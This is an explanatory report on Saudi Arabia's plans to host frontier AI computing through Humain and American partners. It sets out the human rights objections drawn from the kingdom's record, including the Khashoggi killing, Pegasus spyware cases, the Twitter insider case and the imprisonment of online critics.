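# Human rights objections to hosting frontier AI computing in Saudi Arabia

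## What is being built in Saudi Arabia, and who controls it

Saudi Arabia plans to become one of the world's main hosts of computing for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the chips come from American companies, which need a US licence to ship the most advanced ones there. The US government has backed the sales since May 2025, and firms including Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI have agreed to run data centres or supply AI models in the kingdom. Human rights organisations, journalists and some members of Congress object because of how the Saudi state treats its critics. Much of the argument depends on how many machines there are and who controls them.

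### Chips, clusters and megawatts

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. One GPU can do little with a large AI model, so engineers connect thousands of them with fast network links to form a cluster that works as a single machine.

"Frontier AI compute" is shorthand for large clusters of the most advanced chips, able to train or run the strongest models. To train a model, a cluster processes an enormous amount of text or images and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. For the strongest models, this takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer a question or read a document is called inference, and each such task needs only a few chips for a short time. A state can use a model without being able to train one.

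Companies usually give the size of a cluster as the electric power it draws. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes an October 2026 plan in which 14 megawatts (MW) corresponded to about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or somewhat more than 400 chips per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates in its *Satellite Explorer*, an online tracker of large data centres, that the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, has 340 MW. Epoch lists the cluster's owner as SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of Musk's company SpaceX, and its user as Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Most of the confusion about the Saudi deals comes from failing to distinguish who owns a cluster from who uses it.

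### Humain and its owners

Nearly all of the deals go through one company, Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which he chairs. Humain buys chips, builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops an Arabic language model called Allam. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the Japanese phone company Rakuten Mobile.

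Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has bought 49% of Humain for about $2.6 billion in cash and some of its own AI and digital assets, Arab News reported on 1 November in *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). PIF keeps 51%. Since both shareholders answer to the same government, the sale changed where Humain's money comes from more than who controls the company. Private investors may follow. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* that Amin wants to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and that PIF has told its companies to draw less on state funds.

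### What the companies have announced and what is running

The first deals came in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Riyadh. On 13 May Humain and NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership to build "AI factories" with a planned capacity of up to 500 MW over five years. The first supercomputer was to have 18,000 GB300 chips, Nvidia's newest at the time. That month Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, and Humain agreed on a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion.

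The US government granted the licences six months later, in November 2025, the same week the crown prince attended an investment forum in Washington. They allow Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the authorisation as a follow-up to a new US-Saudi partnership agreement on AI. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, received an approval of the same size. Both approvals carry security and reporting conditions, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors.

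At the ratio given above, 35,000 chips would draw about 80 MW. Companies announced far larger plans that same week. Humain and Nvidia spoke of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, though some would go to sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. AWS and Humain planned a zone in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI chips, and xAI planned a 500 MW data centre. The Emirates have since gained a status that lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia had no such status as of September 2026, as Hancock reported, so Humain's growth still depends on American permission.

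Deliveries began slowly. Humain had already installed chips from the American firm Groq when its first Nvidia shipment arrived. Amin announced the shipment at the end of December 2025, but *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs* (Ismail, 2025) does not give the number of chips. He had earlier promised two data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, of up to 100 MW each by the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The Nvidia cluster that Humain put into service on 1 September 2026 was only 1.1 MW, with more than 90% of it in use, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). It probably has fewer than 500 chips and about one three-hundredth of the power of Colossus 1, which makes it much too small to train a frontier model but large enough to run one.

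Besides the Nvidia cluster, Humain has chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, that were serving customers in the kingdom by the end of August, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure*. The American software company Adobe is also moving some of its AI work onto Qualcomm chips at Humain. Neither announcement included a figure in megawatts, so the installed total is uncertain, but it is almost certainly a small fraction of what is planned.

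Those plans also overlap, so adding up the figures in the press releases gives too high a total. In October 2026 Humain announced a further 84 MW of Nvidia chips: 14 MW starting in the last quarter of the year, then 20 MW for its own cloud and 50 MW for an American customer in 2027. The existing 1.1 MW plus the 14 and 20 MW comes to 35.1 MW, the same amount Humain had promised in September for its cloud by 2027, so probably only the American customer's 50 MW was new. EconoTimes notes that Humain did not make clear whether the expansion counts toward its older targets.

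In September, Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 MW) of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. By November it had raised the 2030 target to 3 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's data centres, most of them for ordinary computing, had a total capacity of 467 MW in early 2026. In mid-October Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100 MW centre in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). War is a further risk. In March 2026 drones hit two AWS data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, though Humain says its timetable has not slipped.

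### Four arrangements that the debate often blurs

Control over what a data centre's machines do depends first on the operator, the company that runs them day to day and decides who may use them. It also depends on whether the operator serves its own customers or rents capacity to a tenant. A data centre's capacity in megawatts does not show who controls it. The Saudi deals fall into four groups.

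In the simplest arrangement, Humain owns the chips and runs them itself, as it does in the cluster it opened in September. One of the cluster's first customers is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for business registration, inspections and detecting commercial fraud, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. Humain serves the ministry directly, without an American intermediary. As operator, Humain can also load any open-weight model, which anyone may download and run without a connection to its developer. Some Saudi firms already favour Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Aramco is one of them, according to Fortune (2025). A joint venture in which Humain is the main partner, and AMD and the network company Cisco hold minority stakes, will add as much as 250 MW from 2027.

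The planned AWS zone in Riyadh would give an American cloud company a role in running the data centre. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) states that the two companies plan to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips together, but does not specify who will own them. Humain will also resell AWS services, so a Saudi ministry could use Amazon's systems under a contract with Humain. The project seems to have shrunk, or at least to be starting small. The original plan was for 150,000 chips, but in August 2026 Amazon gave the project's size as up to 50 MW by 2028, which would power about 20,000 B300-class chips, or more if many of them are Amazon's own Trainium chips.

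AWS is also opening a cloud region, a group of data centres for general use, at a planned cost of $5.3 billion. In August the company expected to launch it in December 2026. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi region for government bodies and firms in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). These regions are the American companies' own projects, though people sometimes count them among the Humain deals.

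Foreign tenants make up the largest share of what Humain has announced, and little of their capacity exists yet:

- xAI signed a framework agreement in November 2025 for a site of more than 500 MW. The first phase would be 50 MW, Musk said at the time, and xAI planned to start with about 18,000 GB300s and train future versions of its Grok model on them. The companies named no location, as Oladimeji (2025), in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*, observed, and there seem to be no reports of building work since.
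- Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing for open-weight models, has gone further into detail. It will use 120,000 of Humain's chips and pay Humain a share of the revenue, according to Techstrong IT. Humain was to deliver the first 7,000 by November 2026 and the rest in 2027. The full order is more than three times the number of chips in the November 2025 licence.
- Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) puts the start of operations in late 2027. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) has the first 100 MW ready only in 2028.
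- Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, agreed in July 2026 to a partnership that would give it a dedicated cluster and also produce "sovereign" models, that is, models for a state's own use. The report in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026) calls the planned cluster one of the largest in the region.
- The American customer for 50 MW of Nvidia chips remains unnamed in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The target date is June 2027, subject to a final agreement.

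The last arrangement concerns access to models and need not involve a Saudi data centre. Under the same framework agreement of November 2025, xAI and Humain plan to deploy Grok nationwide for government and private bodies, which Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes as a "unified national AI layer". Humain would build Grok into Humain One, its platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The model could run on Humain's chips, at xAI's planned site or on servers abroad, but the announcement does not specify which. That choice would determine which company could see what a ministry asks the model. Amazon's Bedrock service similarly gives customers access to models from several developers without requiring them to handle any chips.

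| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Whose data they hold | Whose law reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's own clusters | Humain, or its joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Humain | Saudi ministries and firms, some foreign customers | Saudi law; US export rules |
| AWS zone in Riyadh | Unclear | AWS and Humain jointly | Customers of AWS and Humain, Saudi and foreign | Saudi law; US export rules; US law over AWS |
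| Capacity for foreign tenants | Humain for Together AI; otherwise unclear | Varies by contract, mostly unpublished | The tenant's models and its customers' data | Saudi law; US export rules; law of the tenant's home country |
| American models for Saudi ministries and firms | Depends on where the model runs | Depends on where the model runs | Questions and documents from ministries and firms | Saudi law over the users; US law over the supplier |

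Saudi law appears in every row because the kingdom has authority over machines on its soil, whoever owns them, and over its own ministries and firms wherever their software runs. US export rules still apply to chips after they are sold, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls abroad. Export rules are almost the only American control over Humain's own clusters, which are the only ones with a published figure for Nvidia chips in operation.

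Opponents of the deals expect Saudi Arabia to use the new computing power for repression. The state has already used spyware, software that secretly reads a person's phone, against its critics, and its agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Opponents argue that companies that supply or run the machines would share responsibility for the harm. Supporters reply that American suppliers and licence conditions give Washington some control over how Saudi Arabia uses the chips, and that refusing the deals would give up that control and send the kingdom to other sellers. They expect engagement to limit misuse better than staying out.

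## The Saudi record of surveillance and punishment of critics

The objections start from how the Saudi state has treated its critics. British and American courts have examined part of this record, but most of the rest comes from rights groups, which have few ways to check what happens inside the kingdom. According to *Still Not Free* (2026), the annual report of the independent Saudi human rights group ALQST, Saudi courts have routinely held trials in secret since October 2018, and the government allows no independent monitoring of prisons. ALQST's founder, Yahya Assiri, is suing Saudi Arabia in Britain over spyware attacks, so the group also has a stake in the matter.

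### The killing of Jamal Khashoggi

Khashoggi was a Saudi journalist who moved to the United States in 2017 and criticised the crown prince in columns for The Washington Post. On 2 October 2018 he went to the Saudi consulate in Istanbul for papers he needed to marry. Saudi agents killed him inside, and nobody has found his body. Saudi Arabia first denied any knowledge of what had happened. Officials later blamed rogue operators, according to Fox 47 News' *Khashoggi murder*.

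Agnès Callamard conducted the first independent investigation into Jamal Khashoggi's killing. She was then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an outside expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. After about six months of work, she published her findings on 19 June 2019. She concluded that 15 Saudi agents had carried out a premeditated killing for which the Saudi state was responsible, according to the UN statement reprinted in Scoop's *Khashoggi killing* (2019). The evidence included conversations that Turkish intelligence had recorded in the consulate. In them, men discuss cutting a body "into pieces", according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Special rapporteur calls for UN inquiry into murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi* (2019).

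Callamard was more careful about the crown prince's responsibility than about the state's. Her report cites "credible evidence warranting further investigation" of senior officials' personal liability, including the crown prince's, according to Columbia News' *U.N. Says Saudi Prince Had Role in Jamal Khashoggi’s Murder* (2019). Experts she consulted found it "inconceivable" that the crown prince was not at least aware of the operation, according to PEN America's *After Damning UN Report, Human Rights and Press Freedom Advocates Demand Justice*. The difference is partly legal, because a state is responsible for what its agents do in their official role, so Callamard could hold Saudi Arabia responsible without proving who gave the order. Saudi Arabia rejected the report, and an official hinted at legal action, according to 2LT's *Special Rapporteur announces findings of Khashoggi investigation*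 (2019).

In an assessment that the Biden administration released in February 2021, US intelligence agencies judged that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. They based this on his control over decisions in the kingdom, the involvement of a close adviser and members of the royal protective detail, and his support for violent measures against dissidents abroad. The judgment is an inference from how the Saudi government works, and the agencies published no order or intercepted call to support it. They also did not know how far in advance Saudi officials had decided to harm Khashoggi. The Saudi foreign ministry rejected the assessment as false.

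The crown prince denies ordering the killing. In a September 2019 interview with the American network CBS, he said he took responsibility as the country's leader because people working for the government had committed the crime, but that he had not known of it beforehand.

Saudi prosecutors charged eleven people and tried them behind closed doors. In December 2019 the court sentenced five of them to death and three to prison, and acquitted the other three. Khashoggi's sons then announced that they forgave the killers, and in September 2020 the court replaced the death sentences with 20-year prison terms. The prosecution maintained that the killers had not planned the murder, which contradicts Callamard's main finding. It investigated the royal adviser Saud al-Qahtani but brought no charges, citing a lack of evidence. According to the Pace Law Library, Callamard had already found that the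 Saudi and Turkish investigations fell short of international standards.

Saudi Arabia no longer disputes that its agents killed Khashoggi, but it does dispute who authorised them. The US assessment is the strongest public evidence against the crown prince on that point, but the current US president, Donald Trump, does not accept it. ALQST records that when the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025, Trump dismissed the question of the prince's role by saying "things happen".

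### Spyware on critics' phones

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the spyware that features in most of the Saudi cases. NSO has repeatedly said that it sells only to state bodies. A customer can infect a phone by getting its owner to click a link, or through a security flaw that requires no click. Pegasus then copies the data on the phone. The customer can also track the phone's location, record calls and switch on the microphone or camera.

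Much of the forensic evidence comes from Bill Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to human rights. In 2018 the group's researchers found a Saudi customer of NSO targeting dissidents abroad, according to Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying*. One target was Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi activist in Canada who had a popular satirical YouTube show and was in regular contact with Khashoggi.

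Marczak found Abdulaziz with a technique called DNS cache probing. Internet providers keep a temporary record of the addresses their customers' devices recently looked up. Marczak queried these records for the addresses of Pegasus servers and found that devices using two providers in Quebec were looking up the same two servers. The times and places matched Abdulaziz's internet use. Abdulaziz's phone had also received a message with a Pegasus link. Citizen Lab published the finding on 1 October 2018, the day before Khashoggi's death.

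Whoever ran the spyware could probably read what Khashoggi and Abdulaziz wrote to each other. There is no public proof that their messages led to the decision to kill Khashoggi, though Abdulaziz believes they contributed. The evidence from people closer to Khashoggi is mixed. In 2021 Amnesty International reported traces of Pegasus on the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, dating from four days after the killing. The same year Marczak found signs that someone had tried to put Pegasus on the phone of Khashoggi's wife, Hanan Elatr, in April 2018, while she was in custody in the United Arab Emirates. He linked the attempt to an Emirati agency.

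NSO denies any part in the killing. Its then chief executive, Shalev Hulio, told the Israeli news site Ynet in January 2019 that the company had checked all its clients and that Khashoggi "was not targeted by any NSO product or technology". Hulio also denied selling Pegasus to al-Qahtani, but would not confirm or deny that Saudi Arabia was a client. His denial that Khashoggi was targeted may well be true, since it covers only Khashoggi's own devices, and researchers have published no forensic examination of those, but it does not contradict the findings about Abdulaziz.

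### Ghanem Al-Masarir's case in the English courts

Courts have tested Marczak's evidence against Saudi Arabia most fully in the case of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London whose videos have more than 345 million views. The High Court judge Saini (2026) set out the facts in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. In June 2018 Al-Masarir clicked on links in three text messages that purported to come from a newspaper, the delivery company DHL and the website Arab News. Neither of his iPhones would then install system updates, which Pegasus blocks to protect itself. DNS cache probing showed that at least one device on British Telecom's network was contacting Pegasus servers that summer, when Al-Masarir's phones were using the same network.

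To link the attack to a government, Marczak sorted 1,091 Pegasus servers into 36 groups and treated each as belonging to one state customer. The links sent to Al-Masarir belonged to a group Marczak named KINGDOM. The DHL message was almost identical to one Abdulaziz received the same day. All six publicly known KINGDOM targets had a clear connection to Saudi Arabia. They included Assiri, as well as an Amnesty researcher and Ben Hubbard, a journalist writing a book about the crown prince. KINGDOM was also the only customer whose web addresses showed likely infections inside Saudi Arabia. Saini accepted evidence that Saudi Arabia had bought Pegasus in 2017. The case is circumstantial, because nobody has produced a Saudi document ordering the attack, but it is hard to think of another state that would have chosen these six people.

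Saudi Arabia at first contested the claim, arguing that it had immunity as a foreign state and that Al-Masarir had not shown the kingdom was responsible. In August 2022 another High Court judge, Julian Knowles, rejected both arguments. Both sides had submitted evidence, although Saudi Arabia's consisted of two statements from its solicitor. The Court of Appeal dismissed the Saudi appeal after the kingdom failed to put up money for Al-Masarir's legal costs. Saudi Arabia has taken no part in the proceedings since the end of 2023.

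On 26 January 2026 Saini gave judgment without a full trial, finding a "compelling basis" for concluding that Saudi Arabia or its agents had directed or authorised the hacking. He also found Saudi Arabia responsible for an attack in London in August 2018, in which two men followed Al-Masarir from a café and one punched him in the face. The evidence for Saudi responsibility for the attack is weaker, consisting mainly of Saudi Arabia's motive, an earpiece that one attacker wore, and a supposed bystander's boast that "we run the police".

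Neither ruling required the judge to weigh testimony from a Saudi official or any other direct Saudi witness, so the evidence was tested less severely than it would have been in a contested trial. Marczak's methods did face that kind of test in a separate family case about the ruler of Dubai's use of Pegasus. Lawyers cross-examined Marczak for two days, and the judge accepted the evidence.

The court awarded Al-Masarir £3,025,662.83, according to his law firm, Leigh Day (2026). Collecting it will be difficult. Saudi Arabia had paid none of the legal costs the courts had already ordered, and Saini thought Al-Masarir would probably have to enforce the judgment in another country. The legal basis for such claims became firmer on 27 July 2026, when the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain had no immunity from a similar spyware suit (Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims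 to Sue Foreign States*). The ruling should also help Assiri's claim.

A separate American case is sometimes counted as part of the Saudi record. Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, is suing the Emirati company DarkMatter and three of its former executives, whom she accuses of hacking her iPhone to follow her messages and movements. EFF, the American digital rights group that represents her, describes the claim in *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022). Because the Saudi government is not a defendant, a win for al-Hathloul would not by itself prove that Saudi Arabia ordered the hacking.

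### Paid insiders at Twitter

Several years before these attacks, Saudi officials obtained data on critics from inside an American technology company. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. According to Collins (2026), his job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data. PBS reported that neither he nor the other accused employee needed such data for work.

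Abouammo dealt with a close associate of the crown prince, according to the appeal ruling in *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (Bress and Lee, 2024). Trial evidence showed that after meeting a Saudi official in London, Abouammo repeatedly looked up private information about several accounts, including at least one belonging to an influential critic of the royal family. The official then sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and Abouammo moved the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A second $100,000 followed, and Abouammo also received a watch worth $42,000. He told the FBI that the payments were for consulting and produced a fake invoice as proof.

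The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who kept the site running, allegedly took far more. The criminal complaint, which Brewminate (2026) quotes, alleges that between May and November 2015 he opened the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information on at least 33 of them, which suggests that officials were using an insider as well as making formal requests. The data included email addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses, which can reveal roughly where a person is. No court has tested these allegations. When the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) announced the charges, it believed that Alzabarah and a Saudi intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi, were in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government made no immediate comment.

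A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo on six counts in 2022, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and the court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024 the federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025.

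On 11 June 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo's conviction for obstructing the investigation and sent the case back to the appeals court (*Ahmad Abouammo v. United States*, 2026). Abouammo had made the fake invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should have brought that charge there. His other convictions stand, including the one for acting as a foreign agent, according to the Reuters report *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The jury's finding that a Twitter employee secretly worked for Saudi Arabia is therefore intact, and it is among the best-established findings in the record.

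What happened to the people whose data leaked is much harder to show. Abdulaziz sued Twitter for failing to protect his account, but an appeals court ruled that he had filed too late, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024) reports. The ruling did not settle whether the leak had harmed him.

The most serious allegation is that the Twitter insiders exposed Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who had posted satire anonymously. His family inferred this and the timing fits, but no court has confirmed it. Secret police arrested al-Sadhan in March 2018 at the Saudi Red Crescent's headquarters in Riyadh, and the authorities held him for 23 months without acknowledging where he was. In April 2021 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for Twitter posts that ALQST describes as peaceful. His family has heard nothing from him since an appeal hearing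 that August.

### Prison and execution for online speech

Saudi law makes ordinary criticism a crime, so the state can punish most critics without information from secret sources. The Anti-Cybercrime Law of 2007 provides for up to five years in prison for material that harms public order or religious values. The counter-terrorism law, which also covers nonviolent speech, provides for five to ten years for portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings "religion or justice into disrepute".

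The American research group Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 25 points out of 100 for internet freedom, where 100 is the freest. Thirteen of those points are for internet access, which is good in the kingdom. *Saudi Arabia*, part of Freedom House's 2025 survey, gives the country zero out of six both on whether state surveillance respects users' privacy and on whether people can go online without punishment. The scores are expert judgements. The zero for surveillance means that Freedom House sees almost no protection from it, but does not show how many people the state watches or with what equipment.

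Saudi Arabia executed Turki al-Jasser on 14 June 2025, the harshest recent punishment of a journalist. He had written about corruption, women's rights and the Palestinians. Police arrested him in March 2018, and for most of the next seven years he had no contact with the outside world. His family did not know that he was on death row. Saudi Arabia announced that he had committed terrorist crimes, including high treason, but published little else about the case. Freedom House attributes the conviction to his online writing. ALQST finds, slightly more cautiously, that his case fits a pattern in which the authorities treat peaceful dissent as terrorism. The state has shown no other evidence against him, though outsiders cannot rule it out without a public judgment.

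Foreign citizens are also at risk. Saudi police arrested Ahmed al-Doush, a British business analyst at Bank of America, at Riyadh airport in August 2024 as he was about to fly home with his family. The case against him concerned his social media use, and Freedom House reports that it was based on a single post he had deleted. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in May 2025. The sentence was cut on appeal to eight years a month later and to five in April 2026, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026). A UN panel of experts on arbitrary detention has called for his immediate release. In a separate case, a court sitting in secret sentenced the cartoonist Mohammed al-Ghamdi to 23 years for drawings it considered insulting to the Saudi authorities.

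Criticism can draw official attention even when it is not about the royal family. In May 2026 Saudis looked up foreign managers of a state-owned company on LinkedIn and posted complaints that some lacked the qualifications for their jobs. The media regulator then announced that it had questioned 49 citizens over 68 alleged violations. It cited public order and national security but did not explain which posts had broken the law. Because the regulator itself reported the questioning, there is little doubt that it took place.

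The government also asks American platforms to restrict its critics' accounts. Since 30 April 2026, Meta has blocked access in Saudi Arabia to the Facebook accounts of ALQST, Assiri and others at the government's request, CIVICUS Monitor reports. X had received similar requests but had not complied by the time rights groups protested in May.

### Releases and shorter sentences

Saudi Arabia has also freed some critics and reduced some sentences. In early 2025 it released scores of people whom ALQST regards as prisoners of conscience, including Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds. A court had first given her six years for tweets supporting women's rights activists. Judges later raised the sentence to 34 years, then cut it to 27 and finally to four, with another four suspended. Others left prison long before their terms ended, including Sukaynah al-Aithan, who had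 a 40-year sentence. In August 2025 a court reduced the sentence of Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor and women's rights activist, from eleven years to five. It also let foreign diplomats attend for the first time in several years.

These changes matter a great deal to the people concerned, and they show that the authorities sometimes reduce extreme sentences. But former prisoners still face restrictions. Al-Shehab cannot leave the country for eight years, so she cannot finish her degree in Britain. Some others wear electronic tags or are barred from working or using social media. ALQST credits international pressure for some of the shorter sentences but finds the reasons for the releases "hard to fathom".

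Courts have also lengthened sentences. In October 2025 one gave Mohammed al-Bejadi, a veteran human rights activist, a further 25 years after he had already been held more than two years past the end of his last term. Saudi Arabia executed a record 356 people in 2025, by ALQST's count from official announcements. This figure, which opponents of the AI deals often cite, is a poor measure of how the state treats critics because 240 of the executions were for drug offences. Another 45 were for terrorism, which under Saudi law can include peaceful dissent.

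### How the state found its critics

What AI could add depends on how the authorities identified people and gathered evidence against them. They are known to have used four methods, but in several other cases the method is unclear.

| Method | Cases | What the state needed | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware | Abdulaziz, Al-Masarir, Assiri | A supplier such as NSO, and a way to reach the target's phone | Strong: forensic work, and two English rulings in Al-Masarir's case |
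| Insiders | Twitter users in 2014 and 2015 | An employee with access to private data | Strong for Abouammo; untested for Alzabarah |
| Informers | Al-Masarir's false award; Mansour al-Raqiba's private remarks | Someone who could get close to the target | Moderate: witness evidence and rights groups' reports |
| Reading public posts | The 49 people questioned in May 2026 | Staff or software to find and read the posts | Strong that it happened; unclear how officials chose the posts |
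| Unclear | Al-Sadhan, al-Jasser, al-Doush | Unknown | Weak on method, though the punishments are well documented |

The informers used little technology. In 2017 two men met Al-Masarir in London to present a human rights award. One later admitted that the award was fake and that a Saudi government representative had offered them money to contact him. Al-Raqiba, a social media influencer, received a 27-year sentence because someone had secretly recorded him criticising the crown prince's economic plan. He was among those released in 2025.

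Khashoggi's killers knew where he would be because he had visited the consulate four days earlier and arranged to return, so they did not need advanced technology to find him. Surveillance may have helped persuade officials that he was a threat, but the killing required a team of agents and a building that Turkish police could not enter without permission.

More computing power could have helped Saudi officials sort the data they took from Al-Masarir's phone and Twitter's user records, though it would not have given them access to either. A fully infected phone yields years of messages, and Alzabarah allegedly opened the data of more than 6,000 users, which is a lot for a small team to read. Computing power would most clearly help with public posts, which the authorities can already see, because the main limit is the time it takes to find and read the critical ones.

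## The rights groups' case against hosting

Rights groups began objecting to data centres in Saudi Arabia in 2021. They first campaigned about the cloud regions of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, fearing that Saudi officials would access the data stored there. After the first large AI chip deals in 2025, some groups added that the state could use the computing power itself to watch people. The documentary evidence is much stronger for the concern about data access than for the one about surveillance.

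### Campaigns against Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In December 2020 Google agreed with Aramco to set up a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, mostly for business customers. A month later the international digital rights group Access Now and a Canadian legal clinic wrote to ask how Google had assessed the human rights risks. Google replied that there had been an independent assessment and that it had acted on the concerns raised, but did not say how. In May 2021 Amnesty International and 38 other groups and individuals called on Google to halt the project until it could show publicly how it would prevent abuse, according to Amnesty International UK (2021). Rasha Abdul Rahim, the director of Amnesty's technology programme, warned that the project could help the authorities get data on peaceful activists and anyone in the kingdom who expressed dissent.

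Google kept to its plan. At the 2022 annual meeting of its parent company, Alphabet, the campaign group SumOfUs led a shareholder proposal for a human rights assessment of planned cloud centres in countries with poor records. Management recommended voting against it. According to Access Now's *Google's plans in Saudi Arabia*, 57.6% of independent shareholders voted in favour. The proposal still failed, because some Alphabet shares carry more votes than others and the votes of executives, officers and a former chief executive outweighed the rest. Access Now also gives a figure of 17.06%. The wording is unclear, but this is probably the proposal's share of all votes cast. The proposal asked only for an assessment, so the vote does not show that most independent shareholders wanted Google to leave Saudi Arabia.

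Microsoft announced a Saudi cloud region in February 2023, and Human Rights Watch sent it questions the same month. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft answered but asked Human Rights Watch not to publish the replies. Human Rights Watch could report only that the company had cited an industry code on government requests for data and its approach in countries with human rights problems.

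In May 2023, Human Rights Watch and 17 other groups called on Microsoft to suspend its planned investment in Saudi Arabia until it could show how it would reduce the risks. They asked the company to consult people who might be harmed, including rights groups from the region, publish its findings in full, and state which kinds of government request it would refuse. The last demand was the most practical because it would have given outsiders a commitment to hold Microsoft to. *Microsoft and Google may have to surrender people's data to Saudi Arabia* (Porter, 2023) reported that both companies were still going ahead two months later and put Microsoft's planned spending at $2 billion.

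In 2024, after AWS announced its Saudi cloud region, Access Now asked Amazon how it had examined the human rights risks and how it would protect people's data from unlawful government access. Access Now's *Bad for human rights and for business*, published weeks before Amazon's annual meeting that May, calls the reply "brief, inadequate, and dismissive" without quoting it. The group demanded that AWS halt the launch until it had dealt with the risks. In May 2025, AWS expanded its plans by announcing a joint "AI Zone" with Humain. In the remarks quoted in The National (2025), it promoted the zone's "dedicated AWS AI infrastructure" but did not mention safeguards. AWS also went ahead with the cloud region, which is to have three separate zones, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

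None of these campaigns stopped a project. The demands were formally conditional, even those of Access Now, which told Amazon in its headline not to build at all. But the groups listed the documents they wanted to see without saying what result would satisfy them. Given their view of Saudi law, it is hard to think of an assessment Microsoft or Amazon could have published that would have persuaded them to accept a data centre there.

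### How the objection reached AI chips

Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB), a Washington group that also follows Bahrain's neighbours, made the most direct attack on the chip sales. In mid-2025 its *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* argued that the kingdom should not get advanced chips at all. ADHRB pointed to the surveillance of dissidents and to the lack of Saudi law on AI, where the government has issued only unenforceable guidelines. Its main example was facial recognition, which could identify people from street cameras or from what they post online.

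The Gulf Centre for Human Rights was more concerned with Humain's Arabic language model. People increasingly learn about events from such models, and a government could use one to smear its critics. In *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (July 2025), the group predicted that investment in Humain without proper safeguards would further restrict what people can say online. It also objected to the Trump administration's wish to loosen export controls. Activists in the region had spent more than a decade asking governments to tighten them, especially for the cyber tools that states use against critics.

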